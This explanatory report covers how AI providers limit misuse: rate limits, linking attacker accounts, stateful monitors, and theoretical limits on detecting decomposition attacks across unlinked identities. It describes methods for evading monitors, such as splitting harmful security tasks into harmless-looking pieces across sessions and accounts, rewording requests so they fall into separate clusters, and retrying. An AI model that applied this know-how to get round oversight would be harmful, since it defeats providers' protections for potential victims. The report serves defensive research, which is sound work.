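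| Limit per organisation | Most requests per day | Organisations needed for 3 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests a minute | 1.44 million | 3 |
| 2 million new input tokens a minute | About 340,000 | 9 |
| $500 a month | About 100, on average | About 29,000 |

The per-minute limits would hardly have slowed the campaign. They have to accommodate businesses that serve thousands of users at once, so ordinary work almost never reaches them. The spending cap is far stricter because it covers a whole month, but a new account making 850 requests a day could still use its $500 in under four days, and the operators could then switch to another account. The campaign's accounts may also have had higher caps or used subscriptions, which have their own limits.

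### Counting by operator

After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The accounts in the first pool had connected through household internet addresses and used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, so they would have looked like thousands of small customers in a count per address, email or card.

The remedy is to set one limit for all of an operator's accounts combined. Suppose a provider knows that 3,500 accounts belong to the same operator and allows them 10,000 requests a day in total. Each account then gets about three, and opening another 3,500 gains the operator nothing, as long as the provider links them to the others. In the formula, N no longer matters because L applies to the operator.

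An "organisation" in a provider's billing system may not be a real one. The studio behind the fake dating apps used many throwaway organisations, and each would have had its own allowance. Payment sources are harder to multiply, but a bank or card company can issue many virtual cards to one customer, and the provider sees only different card numbers unless it can learn who holds them. The provider can also limit how many new accounts it accepts from one card or device each month, which restricts N directly.

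Counting by reseller network is broader still. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a joint limit on the network would have slowed all three companies without the provider having to attribute each request. It would also have slowed any ordinary customers of the same reseller. The risk of slowing ordinary users grows when the link between accounts is weak, such as an internet address shared by a whole university. A sensible provider would set a high limit for a verified company and a much lower one for a group of accounts that only seem connected.

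### One request is enough

A volume limit can't stop harm that needs almost no volume. If V is 1, N is 1, whatever the limit. The reseller's customer who drafted a grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus needed about an hour. The researcher who worked on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, an ordinary pace for a scientist with a long project.

Network intrusions need more requests, but not enough to stand out. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Agents on Zheng and colleagues' platform typically started a new request about every eight seconds during a series of tool calls. At that pace, one agent would make about 1,300 requests in three hours, not much more than in the largest 1 per cent of sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data.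 A limit low enough to interrupt the intrusion would also interrupt the developers running those sessions.

### What limits contain

Limits work best against losses that grow with use. A company that sets its own monthly spending limit at $2,000 can't lose much more than that if someone steals its API key, while a company that relies on the cap for Anthropic's "Scale" tier could lose up to $200,000. Anthropic also lets customers divide their account into workspaces with separate limits, so if a thief exhausts the limit on one, the company's programs in other workspaces can keep running. But a thief who stays within the owner's normal spending won't reach a limit.

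Limits also contain agents that go wrong without anyone attacking them. Liu and colleagues found that 9 per cent of users' instructions to the agent led to repeated failures and retries, with a median of 36 model calls each. Most such loops end by themselves. A loop that didn't end and made a request every eight seconds would stay far below a limit of 1,000 requests a minute. But it would cost about $1,700 a day, so a $500 spending cap would stop it after about seven hours.

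Volume limits affect mass extraction more than any other form of misuse, but Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A limit that cuts a campaign from 151 million exchanges to 50 million may still leave the rival with enough. Anthropic also tries to make each exchange less useful to attackers, and Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. A student model learns less from each stolen transcript as a result, so the attacker presumably needs more of them.

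Some developers avoid the limits by collecting conversations that other people have already paid for. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations. Each user of such a service may send no more requests than any other programmer.

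## Linking accounts that serve one operation

A joint limit on an operator's accounts only works if the provider knows which accounts belong to the operator. Social networks have the same problem, because people who sell fake popularity need a lot of accounts. The networks look for accounts that have something in common, such as an IP address, a device or a bank card. They also look for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at the same time, and for odd patterns in who is connected to whom. A group can stand out in these ways even if each account looks normal by itself.

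### Likes in lockstep

On Facebook, users can "Like" the page of a business or organisation, and a page with many Likes looks popular. Attackers who sell Likes can't easily get new accounts, so they reuse their accounts for one customer after another. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that Facebook used to detect this reuse by searching for groups of at least n users who all Liked the same m pages, with the Likes for each page close together in time. The group may Like one page in January and the next in July, as long as its members act together each time.

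The real values of n and m are secret, but the paper gives an example with 20 users, 5 pages and a period of one week. Someone with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on the first four pages. From the fifth page on, a 20th Like within a week would complete the pattern, so only 19 accounts could safely Like each page. An attacker with 100 pages to promote could quickly add

4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824

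What Beutel and colleagues call "multi-user rate limiting" leaves an attacker with fewer Likes than the 100,000 otherwise possible. It works much like a joint limit on the operator, except that Facebook doesn't need to know who the operator is. An attacker who planned ahead could get more Likes, but finding the best plan was an unsolved mathematical problem at the time.

In February 2013, Facebook investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the program had caught, and in every case the Likes came from deceit. Fake accounts produced the Likes in only five of the groups. Malicious browser extensions produced them in 13, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who didn't know what their browser was doing. Facebook removed some of their recent Likes and stopped them from Liking pages for a month.

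### How SynchroTrap finds a group

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system for Facebook and Instagram that handles both actions a user can take only once, such as Liking a page, and actions a user can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. In one example, 450 accounts spent a week uploading photos that advertised diet pills, switching among a small set of IP addresses. A random sample of 450 normal accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses.

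SynchroTrap reduces each action to three facts: who did it, when, and either where it came from (an IP address) or what it was aimed at (such as a page). Actions by two accounts match if they share an address or target and happen within a set period, such as an hour. The similarity of accounts A and B is then

similarity = matched actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

Suppose two accounts each upload ten photos from the same address in a week, and eight of the uploads match. Their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. Two strangers who each upload ten photos over the same café's Wi-Fi, with only one match, would score 1/19, or about 0.05.

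The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity meets a threshold. All accounts connected by a chain of links form one group, even if the first account in the chain has little in common with the last. An honest user can therefore end up in a bad group by being linked to one similar account. To reduce this risk, Facebook ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost every member of larger groups was malicious.

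Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, which makes about 180 quadrillion pairs of accounts, too many to compare. SynchroTrap therefore compares only accounts that share an address or a target. An address with 100 users produces 4,950 pairs, and most addresses had fewer users.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's staff checked random samples from five kinds of activity, and at least 99 per cent of the accounts in each sample were malicious. Where a comparison was possible, Facebook's other defences had missed about three quarters or more of them. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap itself missed, and by design it ignored operations with fewer than 200 accounts.

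Attackers can try to hide by spreading their actions over more hours or more addresses. Cao and colleagues derive an upper limit on how many accounts could use one address without detection, but for a week divided into one-hour periods, that limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, too high to matter in practice. Cost probably restrains attackers more. They pay for the machines they use, and their customers often want a certain number of Likes by a certain date.

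SynchroTrap was slow, taking a few hours for its daily comparisons and about 15 more for its weekly analysis. Facebook could wait because it could undo much of the damage by cancelling the campaign's Likes and follows. It cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group, to spare the genuine activity of people whose accounts had been hijacked. An AI provider can't take back an answer or reverse a break-in, so it needs to link sessions while the operation is still under way.

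### Judging an account by its neighbours

Facebook later used the connections around an account to classify it. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) observe that an attacker controls how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. Their system therefore calculates more than 20,000 features from an account's friends, groups, devices and IP addresses, and from the accounts and objects connected to those. To save computation, it samples at most 50 neighbours for each feature.

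The system ignores the account's own direct features. In an earlier spam-detection experiment, the model relied so heavily on whether a user had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who had. Spammers could also have avoided that signal by putting the address in a picture.

Facebook ran the new system on accounts that had passed its early checks. Over a month, an average of 3.8 per cent of active accounts were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2 per cent without the system, a reduction of 27 per cent. Precision stayed at 97 per cent or higher. In a separate test on such accounts, the system found half of the abusive ones at a precision of 95 per cent.

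The method works poorly on accounts with few connections. This matters more on an AI service, where customers don't have friends and don't need them to do harm, than on Facebook, where an isolated account reaches few people. An AI provider can link accounts that share bank cards, IP addresses or email domains, but a careful operator uses different ones for each account.

The operator will find it harder to keep the work itself separate across accounts, because the pieces of an operation have to fit together. A provider could, for example, use SynchroTrap's method with the victim's network as the shared target, since an agent's commands often name the machines it connects to. This would still miss sessions that never mention the victim, such as those used only to write the malware.

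### Tasks that look harmless in pieces

Brown and colleagues tested how well an ordinary monitor detects attacks split into harmless-looking jobs, as GTG-1002's were. In their test attacks, one program divided a security task into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and gave each job to an agent in a separate session.

The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text in a small test system. At a modest false-positive rate, the ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that split the task within a single conversation, but only about 20 per cent of those spread over separate sessions. It typically stopped the single-conversation attacks while they were still gaining access, whereas the distributed ones could carry out almost the whole exploit before being detected.

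The model that directed the attacks was fairly weak and solved none of the hard puzzles alone. When it could pass jobs to GPT-5.2, a stronger model, it solved 37 to 40 per cent of them. The stronger model therefore supplied the missing skill without seeing the whole task. A monitor may not catch this kind of misuse by reading one session more carefully, because that session may not contain enough evidence.

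### The stateful monitor, step by step

The researchers' stateful monitor processes each new request as follows:

1. A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the embeddings in it. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
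4. The cluster stores its suspicious entries in order of their scores, without duplicates.
5. If the request or the cluster passes a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse the request. If neither does, the request goes through.

The monitor adds up a cluster's highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose a provider refuses single requests only above 0.9, and five accounts each send one that scores 0.45. A monitor that checks each request separately would let them all through. If all five are in the same cluster, their scores add up to 2.25, which would trigger a review at a threshold of 2. The monitor also requires a certain number of requests above a minimum score, so a cluster can't trigger a review just by collecting thousands of harmless ones.

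In the final step, the model is instructed to treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions. The researchers used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for the first score, the final decision and the ordinary monitor in their comparison, so any improvement should come from the extra context rather than from a more capable model.

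### Why cluster centres save work

If a provider has stored a million earlier requests in 5,000 clusters, comparing a new request with the cluster centres takes 5,000 comparisons. Comparing it with every stored request would take a million, and regrouping all the requests each time a new one arrives would take about 500 billion.

With N stored requests and M clusters, the work for each new request grows with N² if the monitor regroups everything, with N if it searches every stored request, and roughly with M if it checks only the cluster centres. The saving depends on M staying much smaller than N, so the monitor merges two clusters when the same requests keep falling into both. In the experiments, its memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

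This shortcut loses some accuracy. A cluster's centre describes its typical member, so a request can closely resemble an unusual member and still be far from the centre. The monitor might then send the request to another cluster and never compare it with that member.

### What the monitor caught

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues inserted each attack at random points in a stream of harmless conversations taken from records of coding agents and web chats. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

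| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | False-positive rate | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Stateful | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.47% | 65.8% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 without refusing any more honest users, but it still missed a third of the campaigns.

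The paper reports that the advantage shrinks as the harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because its rows use different false-positive rates. A plausible reason is that with more traffic, each cluster collects more harmless requests that happen to get high scores, which pushes its total towards the threshold. The provider then has to raise the threshold, which makes small campaigns harder to detect.

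The stateful monitor also stopped attacks sooner. With the larger amount of harmless traffic, the paper's measure of delay fell by about 30 per cent, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. However, this result used a more sensitive setting, with a false-positive rate of 4.3 per cent. At that setting, the stateful monitor caught 85 per cent of campaigns, compared with 68.3 per cent for the ordinary monitor. The measure counts a missed campaign as lasting to the end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than from noticing the same ones earlier.

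For about 99 per cent of requests, the extra checks added little delay beyond that of the ordinary monitor, because only the rest had to wait for the language model to read a cluster's entries.

### What 1.47 per cent means at scale

At the illustrative provider, which handles 10 million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1.47 per cent would cause wrongful refusals in about 147,000 harmless conversations daily. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations, only about one in 1,470 flagged conversations would be a real attack, and checking every flagged conversation would take about 3,000 reviewers.

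The ordinary monitor made just as many mistakes at that setting and caught fewer campaigns. With that many mistakes, a provider could use either monitor, as tested, only to refuse requests and not to close accounts. If the mistakes fell evenly on everyone, a developer with five conversations a day would have one interrupted about every two weeks. But they would probably fall mostly on people who do security work, some of whom might be interrupted every day.

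The provider would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent, roughly 150 times lower, to get down to 1,000 wrongful refusals a day. Raising the thresholds would lower the rate but also reduce recall. A further screening stage could examine whole clusters instead of single conversations, which would save a lot of time if many false alarms come from the same few clusters.

The stateful monitor's mistakes are also harder to explain to customers. An ordinary monitor refuses a request because of something in the customer's own conversation, which the customer can reread. The stateful monitor may refuse a request because of what other customers asked, and the provider can't show one customer another's prompts. An appeal would need a reviewer who can see the whole cluster of accounts.

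### Two failures found in testing

Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request went to, which a real attacker normally couldn't see.

The researchers found that superficial changes in wording could cause the embedding model to split one operation across neighbouring clusters, where the evidence built up too slowly to trigger a timely review. They changed the monitor to assign each request to a set of related clusters and use the evidence from all of them.

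The testers also found that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which caused many false alarms. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the entries by suspicion and shows the language model only the top few. Drawing on more clusters brings in more requests from unrelated users, but the ranking keeps most of them out.

To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

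### One user's memory instead of everyone's

An earlier project by some of the same researchers kept a separate memory for each user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of biology and cybersecurity questions that weak models couldn't answer and well-protected models refused, to test whether a detector could recognise the harmless-looking pieces an attacker might break them into.

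A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a small model trained to recognise unsafe text, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single pieces. After extra training on examples of the attack, it reached 0.76.

To add memory, the researchers kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge them together. Simply keeping the most recent requests would let an attacker push out the harmful ones by sending harmless ones. With a larger general-purpose model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the memory is much more useful to a model that can reason about its contents. Attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still raise the false-positive rate considerably.

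The main weakness of this defence is that the provider has to trace all the requests to one user. If an attacker spreads requests evenly across ten accounts, each account's memory holds only a tenth of the evidence. The 2026 monitor avoids this by grouping requests by content, but it can also put unrelated people in the same cluster. A provider could combine the two methods by keeping one memory for accounts that payment records or devices show have the same owner, and using content clusters for accounts it can't link any other way.

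### Clio's clusters

*Clio* (2024) presents a system Anthropic already had for clustering conversations with Claude and describing in general terms what people use the model for. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task. The software converts the summaries into embeddings and clusters them with k-means, a standard method that groups items around a chosen number of centres. It then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category such as writing assistance and narrow it down to help with a dark comedy.

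*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, describes the system's protections. The model that summarises a conversation is instructed to leave out personal details. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50. Finally, another model grades each cluster's description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

Clio can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to look for, but it isn't designed to stop a request in progress. Brown and colleagues consider repeated clustering of all earlier conversations too slow and expensive for live monitoring. Clio drops small clusters because a description of a few conversations might identify somebody, so it would miss an operation with 30 sessions unless they fell into a larger cluster. Facebook also ignored small groups when it used SynchroTrap, but it did so to avoid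 mistakes.

The stateful monitor can act on just a few entries, but it offers customers much less privacy than Clio because it has to store the text of suspicious requests from many of them and show it to a model. A provider could use a system like Clio to discover a new type of operation and a faster monitor to stop the next one. Cao and colleagues proposed a similar use for SynchroTrap, whose findings could supply attackers' IP addresses and other signs to near-real-time classifiers.

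### Puzzles and simulated customers

Facebook tested its systems on real users, whereas the evidence for the stateful monitor comes from simulated traffic. One simulated stream had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At the illustrative provider, harmful conversations would be a thousand times rarer.

The harmless conversations came from public collections, mostly of software and web tasks, where professional security work is probably rare. Real traffic includes penetration testers, students on security courses and people who solve security puzzles for fun. These customers would produce clusters of suspicious requests from many accounts, which is the pattern the monitor is meant to detect, so it could flag a popular university course as a campaign. The false-positive rate on real traffic might therefore be higher than 1.47 per cent, or at least very high for these groups.

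The attacks were probably also more alike than real ones, because the same program directed all of them. If it phrased its jobs similarly, the pieces would have been easier to cluster than the work of several criminals with different tools. The human testers' attacks were more varied, but the testers were looking for weaknesses, so their success rate doesn't show how well the monitor would do against typical attackers.

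A security puzzle is also short, takes place in a small test system and has one correct answer, whereas a real intrusion may last for weeks and involve a victim's own software, long waits and a lot of routine work. The experiment leaves out the question of permission too. The researchers told the monitor to treat the puzzles as forbidden and ordinary software work as allowed, and they stress that real providers needn't refuse such puzzles. The experiment therefore tests whether a monitor can recognise scattered pieces of security work, but not whether it can tell a criminal's work from a defender's.

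A provider could fill some of these gaps by running the monitor in shadow mode on its own traffic and having people check a random sample of the flagged clusters, as Facebook did. It could also estimate recall by having its testers run distributed attacks from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many the monitor finds.

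## Limits of detection when accounts cannot be linked

A stateful monitor can only add up evidence from requests it has linked. If an attacker's accounts share no bank card, device or IP address, and their requests resemble those of ordinary customers, the monitor may be unable to link them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how well any defence could do in that situation against decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The results are mostly discouraging, although they rest on assumptions that don't always hold for agents.

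### What the service can connect and who gets the answers

Sun and colleagues group requests in two ways. A "linkable group" is a set of requests the service can connect, for example because they came from the same account. An "access coalition" is a set of requests whose answers reach one party, who can combine them.

The service can observe groups of linkable accounts, but the harm depends on the coalitions using them. A reseller's account may serve a dozen unrelated coalitions, and an attacker with four unconnected accounts is a single coalition that appears as four groups.

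Detection is much easier when an attacker uses only one account, as *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) assumes. The paper describes a monitor that lists the capabilities each user ID has obtained and raises an alarm when the list contains enough components of a known kind of attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the list, so they can't dilute the evidence.

### Two worlds with the same records

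Suppose a harmful program needs three ordinary components, A, B and C, and three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts could belong to one attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers who each want one component for their own work. Suppose also that the wording, times, IP addresses and payment details are the same in both cases.

Any rule the service applies uses these records and perhaps some random numbers. Given the same records and random numbers, it makes the same decision about A in both worlds, so the history is still identical when B arrives, and likewise when C does. If the rule allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks C, it stops the attacker in the first world but refuses an innocent stranger in the second.

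A more capable monitor has the same problem. It could read the model's draft answer, examine the model's internal activity or retrain on past traffic, but it would derive all of this from the same records. It would need information from another source to tell the two worlds apart.

This means a monitor cannot be certain, but it can still guess well. If three strangers rarely ask for A, B and C within the same hour, a monitor that flags the combination could be right most of the time. Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor depends on such patterns. To calculate how much protection is possible, Sun and colleagues therefore add the stronger assumption that an attacker's request for a component is statistically indistinguishable from an honest one.

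### When newness gives an attacker away

Account histories can make that assumption false in a way that helps the defender. Suppose the same engineers request component C every week through accounts the service knows, while attackers always use new accounts. The service can then allow C for familiar accounts and block it for new ones. An honest engineer loses only the first request, which is a smaller share of the total each time the engineer returns. In Sun and colleagues' data, such a rule could stop every attack that made only one attempt, while blocking about 0.8 per cent of honest requests for the same capabilities.

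If honest users also arrive through new accounts, the service cannot use newness to identify attackers, and it has to block honest users as often as attackers. Stopping every attack then meant blocking 17.5 per cent of the honest requests. The requests were the same in both cases, and only their division among accounts differed. Across 800 random divisions between these extremes, the median attack success rate was 80 per cent when the rule could block only 1 per cent of honest requests.

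A security product that companies buy on annual contracts is probably close to the favourable case, while a chatbot with a free trial and a stream of new users is closer to the unfavourable one. Resellers make detection harder because they can send a regular user's requests through a different account each time.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a similar problem in online communities. In its model, strangers meet repeatedly, each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone can change their name freely. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than treating all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have earned a reputation.

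### A four-part task and a budget of 1 per cent

Suppose a harmful task has four parts, and for each part the service receives one request from the attacker and one from an honest user. The attacker needs all four parts, so the service can stop the task by withholding just one. But it can't tell which of the two requests for that part is the attacker's, so it must refuse both. It therefore refuses one of the four honest requests.

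If the service may refuse only 1 per cent of honest requests, it can afford this one time in 25. Its best policy is to switch the block on at random 4 per cent of the time, so the attacker succeeds in the other 96 per cent of cases. In general,

attack success = 1 − budget / cost of stopping every attack

where the budget and the cost are both shares of the honest requests for the same capabilities. If the budget exceeds the cost, no attack succeeds.

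Sun and colleagues' benchmark gives almost the same result. It has 91 tasks with 365 parts, or about four each. If each part gets one honest request, withholding one part of every task blocks 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.9 per cent. If the service can block only 1 per cent of honest requests, the attacker again has a 96 per cent chance of success. In the full dataset, some parts have fewer honest users than others, so the service can withhold the least popular part of each task. This lowers the share of honest requests blocked to 17.5 per cent, but with a 1 per cent limit, attacks still succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

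### Why repeated attempts remove the favourable case

These calculations give everyone one attempt at each part. If an attempt at a guarded part has a chance s of getting through, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a rule stops nine attempts in ten, s is 0.1, and the attacker has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success after 10 independent attempts and a 99.5 per cent chance after 50. A service that kept a record of its refusals could make later attempts harder, so they would no longer be independent. But it would have to recognise a later attempt as a repeat, which is difficult when the account and the wording are both new.

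As k grows, the attacker's chance approaches certainty unless s is exactly zero. In the favourable case, s is zero only if a new account can never get the guarded part, however often its owner asks. Honest newcomers also ask again, and each refusal uses up some of the budget. Sun and colleagues calculate that with a 1 per cent budget, the success rate in the favourable case rises from zero with one attempt to 37 per cent with two and 92 per cent with 16.

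Those last figures depend on counting every refused request. If the service instead counts an honest user's job once, and only when every attempt at it fails, the researchers' formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. Someone refused 16 times is worse off than someone refused once, but hardly 16 times worse off. A provider that measures harm per person therefore has more leeway than the 92 per cent suggests, though it still has to keep s at zero.

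Retries also give the attacker information. In simulations, a program that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked its requests reached a median success rate of 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for one that never changed its approach. The service learns much less, because blocking a request doesn't show whether it came from an attacker or a customer.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

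The theory was tested on synthetic programming tasks from computer security, run only on isolated machines. A task qualified only if a commercial model refused the whole task but answered each part separately. Of 491 candidates, 262 qualified. In the rest, some parts didn't work or didn't fit together, so splitting up a task often fails even when nobody is monitoring.

Ninety-one of the qualifying tasks had at least ten "matched" honest requests for every part, 11,393 in all. Language models wrote these requests in harmless contexts, and the answers had to pass the same tests as the answers to the attacker's requests. A policy could block at most 1 per cent of the matched requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic.

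The ten policies were a baseline with no defence, eight practical methods, and one with exact information about which part each request supplied. The table shows results for six of the ten on the main test tasks, with one attempt per part.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Matched honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Language model that judges a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% |
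| Classifier based on words and phrases | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Language model that looks for known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Comparison with known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact knowledge of parts, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

The other four, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor, stayed within the caps but let every attack through. When the policy with exact knowledge kept a separate record for each account, it refused no honest users, but attackers with new accounts always succeeded against it too.

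Another test used 11 families of tasks that the defences had not seen. With the largest number of matched honest requests, every policy that met both caps let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. An easier trial was meant to check that the benchmark could register a working defence. In that trial, comparison with known parts stopped every single-attempt attack within the caps, but 98.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when attackers could try twice.

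The experiment's design partly determined the outcome. The researchers rotated which of the matched requests for a part counted as the attacker's, so the wording couldn't identify the attacker. This is a fair test of the theory, but it doesn't show that real attackers write like honest customers.

Four of the practical monitors were also handicapped because they relied on a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly all the matched honest requests opened with a background passage longer than that, so the model never reached their questions. A provider's own monitor could do better. The policy with exact knowledge didn't have this handicap, so its 22.3 per cent is stronger evidence of a real limit.

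The 1 per cent cap is also stricter than it sounds, because it covers only honest requests for the same capabilities as an attack. In one of the simulations, such requests made up 0.061 per cent of honest traffic, so a policy that refused a quarter of them would refuse only about one in 6,400 honest requests overall. Sun and colleagues reject measuring refusals against all honest traffic, because adding unrelated requests lowers the percentage without helping anyone the service refused. But a provider that feared a catastrophe might accept those refusals, much as Anthropic did when it blocked most biology questions on Fable 5.

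### How well the assumptions fit agents

The theory assumes a fixed set of harmful tasks and an ideal defender who recognises every part of each one. These assumptions favour the defender, since a real provider can't list everything attackers will want next year.

The assumption that new identities are free favours the attacker only slightly, because attacks on the unseen tasks used between three and six accounts on average, depending on the policy. At 26 cents per American phone verification, verifying that many accounts would cost less than two dollars.

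The most important factor for agents is whether the attacker can use the answers away from the service. Anyone can copy text or code and combine it elsewhere, but an agent that breaks into a network has to act on a particular victim's systems. Three strangers are unlikely to have honest reasons to log in to the same hospital's database with the same stolen password. In the formula, withholding a part that no honest user requests does honest users no harm, so the provider could stop the whole attack if it could see the target and knew that the hospital hadn't hired a penetration tester.

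Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common such attacks are. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that an estimate would require private logs.

### Older work on Sybil attacks

Security researchers call it a "Sybil attack" when one party pretends to be many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store copies of one another's files. Ten copies offer little protection if nine of the ten computers are the same machine under different names.

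Without a trusted authority to verify identities, computers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one computer couldn't do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles in a short time. Douceur showed that a machine with ten times the minimum resources can still pass as ten machines. If the tests don't all happen at once, as with CAPTCHAs at sign-up, one machine can take them one after another and pass as any number of machines.

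An AI provider is a central authority and can ask for documents, so it can detect false identities more easily than the computers Douceur describes. But its defences also need to be stricter. A peer-to-peer system can often tolerate some false identities if enough of the others are honest, whereas an attacker with a four-part task needs at most four accounts with an AI provider. Cutting the attacker's supply from 1,000 accounts to 10 may therefore achieve nothing.

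Later methods for social networks used friendships to detect fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that systems such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest users are well connected to one another and have few links to fake accounts. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) found that most fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, had no links to other fakes. Even the fakes that were linked to each other did not form groups tight enough for such methods to detect.

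### The ways out

Sun and colleagues suggest several remedies, which either give the service information missing from its traffic records or restrict what an attacker can do. Agent products can provide some of these remedies.

Reliable linkage means knowing when two accounts belong to the same person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company's ID checks can apply when users try to access certain capabilities. If the same person verified two accounts, a provider could link them. Friedman and Resnick proposed a more private version, in which an issuer gives each person exactly one identifier per community, unrelated to their real name.

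Both versions fail if people lend or sell their identities. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes this failure in Idena, a network that verified people with tests they all took at the same time, as Douceur's argument requires. Operators paid participants for access to their accounts, and by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts.

A provider can easily make accounts costly to open, but to deter someone who needs only four, each would have to cost close to a quarter of what the attack is worth. Friedman and Resnick note that entry fees also keep out honest people who have little to gain from joining.

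A provider can **control how outputs are executed** when it runs the agent's tools. It could stop the agent from connecting to any network that the customer hasn't registered, whichever account gives the instruction. Even then, it can't stop a user from copying an answer off the screen. Customers also increasingly want to run the tools themselves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, from May 2026, describes a way for companies to keep code execution and sensitive files on their own systems while Anthropic runs the loop that directs the agent. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that OpenAI added local execution to its agent toolkit in April. Developers who build their own harness on the API already run the tools themselves.

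Delayed verification would mean holding back a sensitive result or action until someone had checked a fact outside the conversation, such as whether a network's owner had ordered a security test. An agent that works for hours can wait for the check more easily than a person in a chat can, but the delay would still be too annoying for anything except rare, high-risk steps.

**Scoped authorisation** gives a capability only to approved customers, for an agreed purpose. It is currently the most practical remedy for agents, because the provider needs to deny unapproved customers only one capability that a harmful task requires. OpenAI's Daybreak programme restricts some security work this way. Approved customers get fewer refusals, but only in the workspace or API project named in their approval, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. GPT-6 Cyber,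 a specialised model, requires a separate approval, and its API checks that requests come from an approved IP address.

Daybreak's customers also agree to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI can enforce the limits on projects and IP addresses in software, but it has to rely largely on the customer's word that a test is authorized.

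## How attackers adapt and how quickly defenders respond

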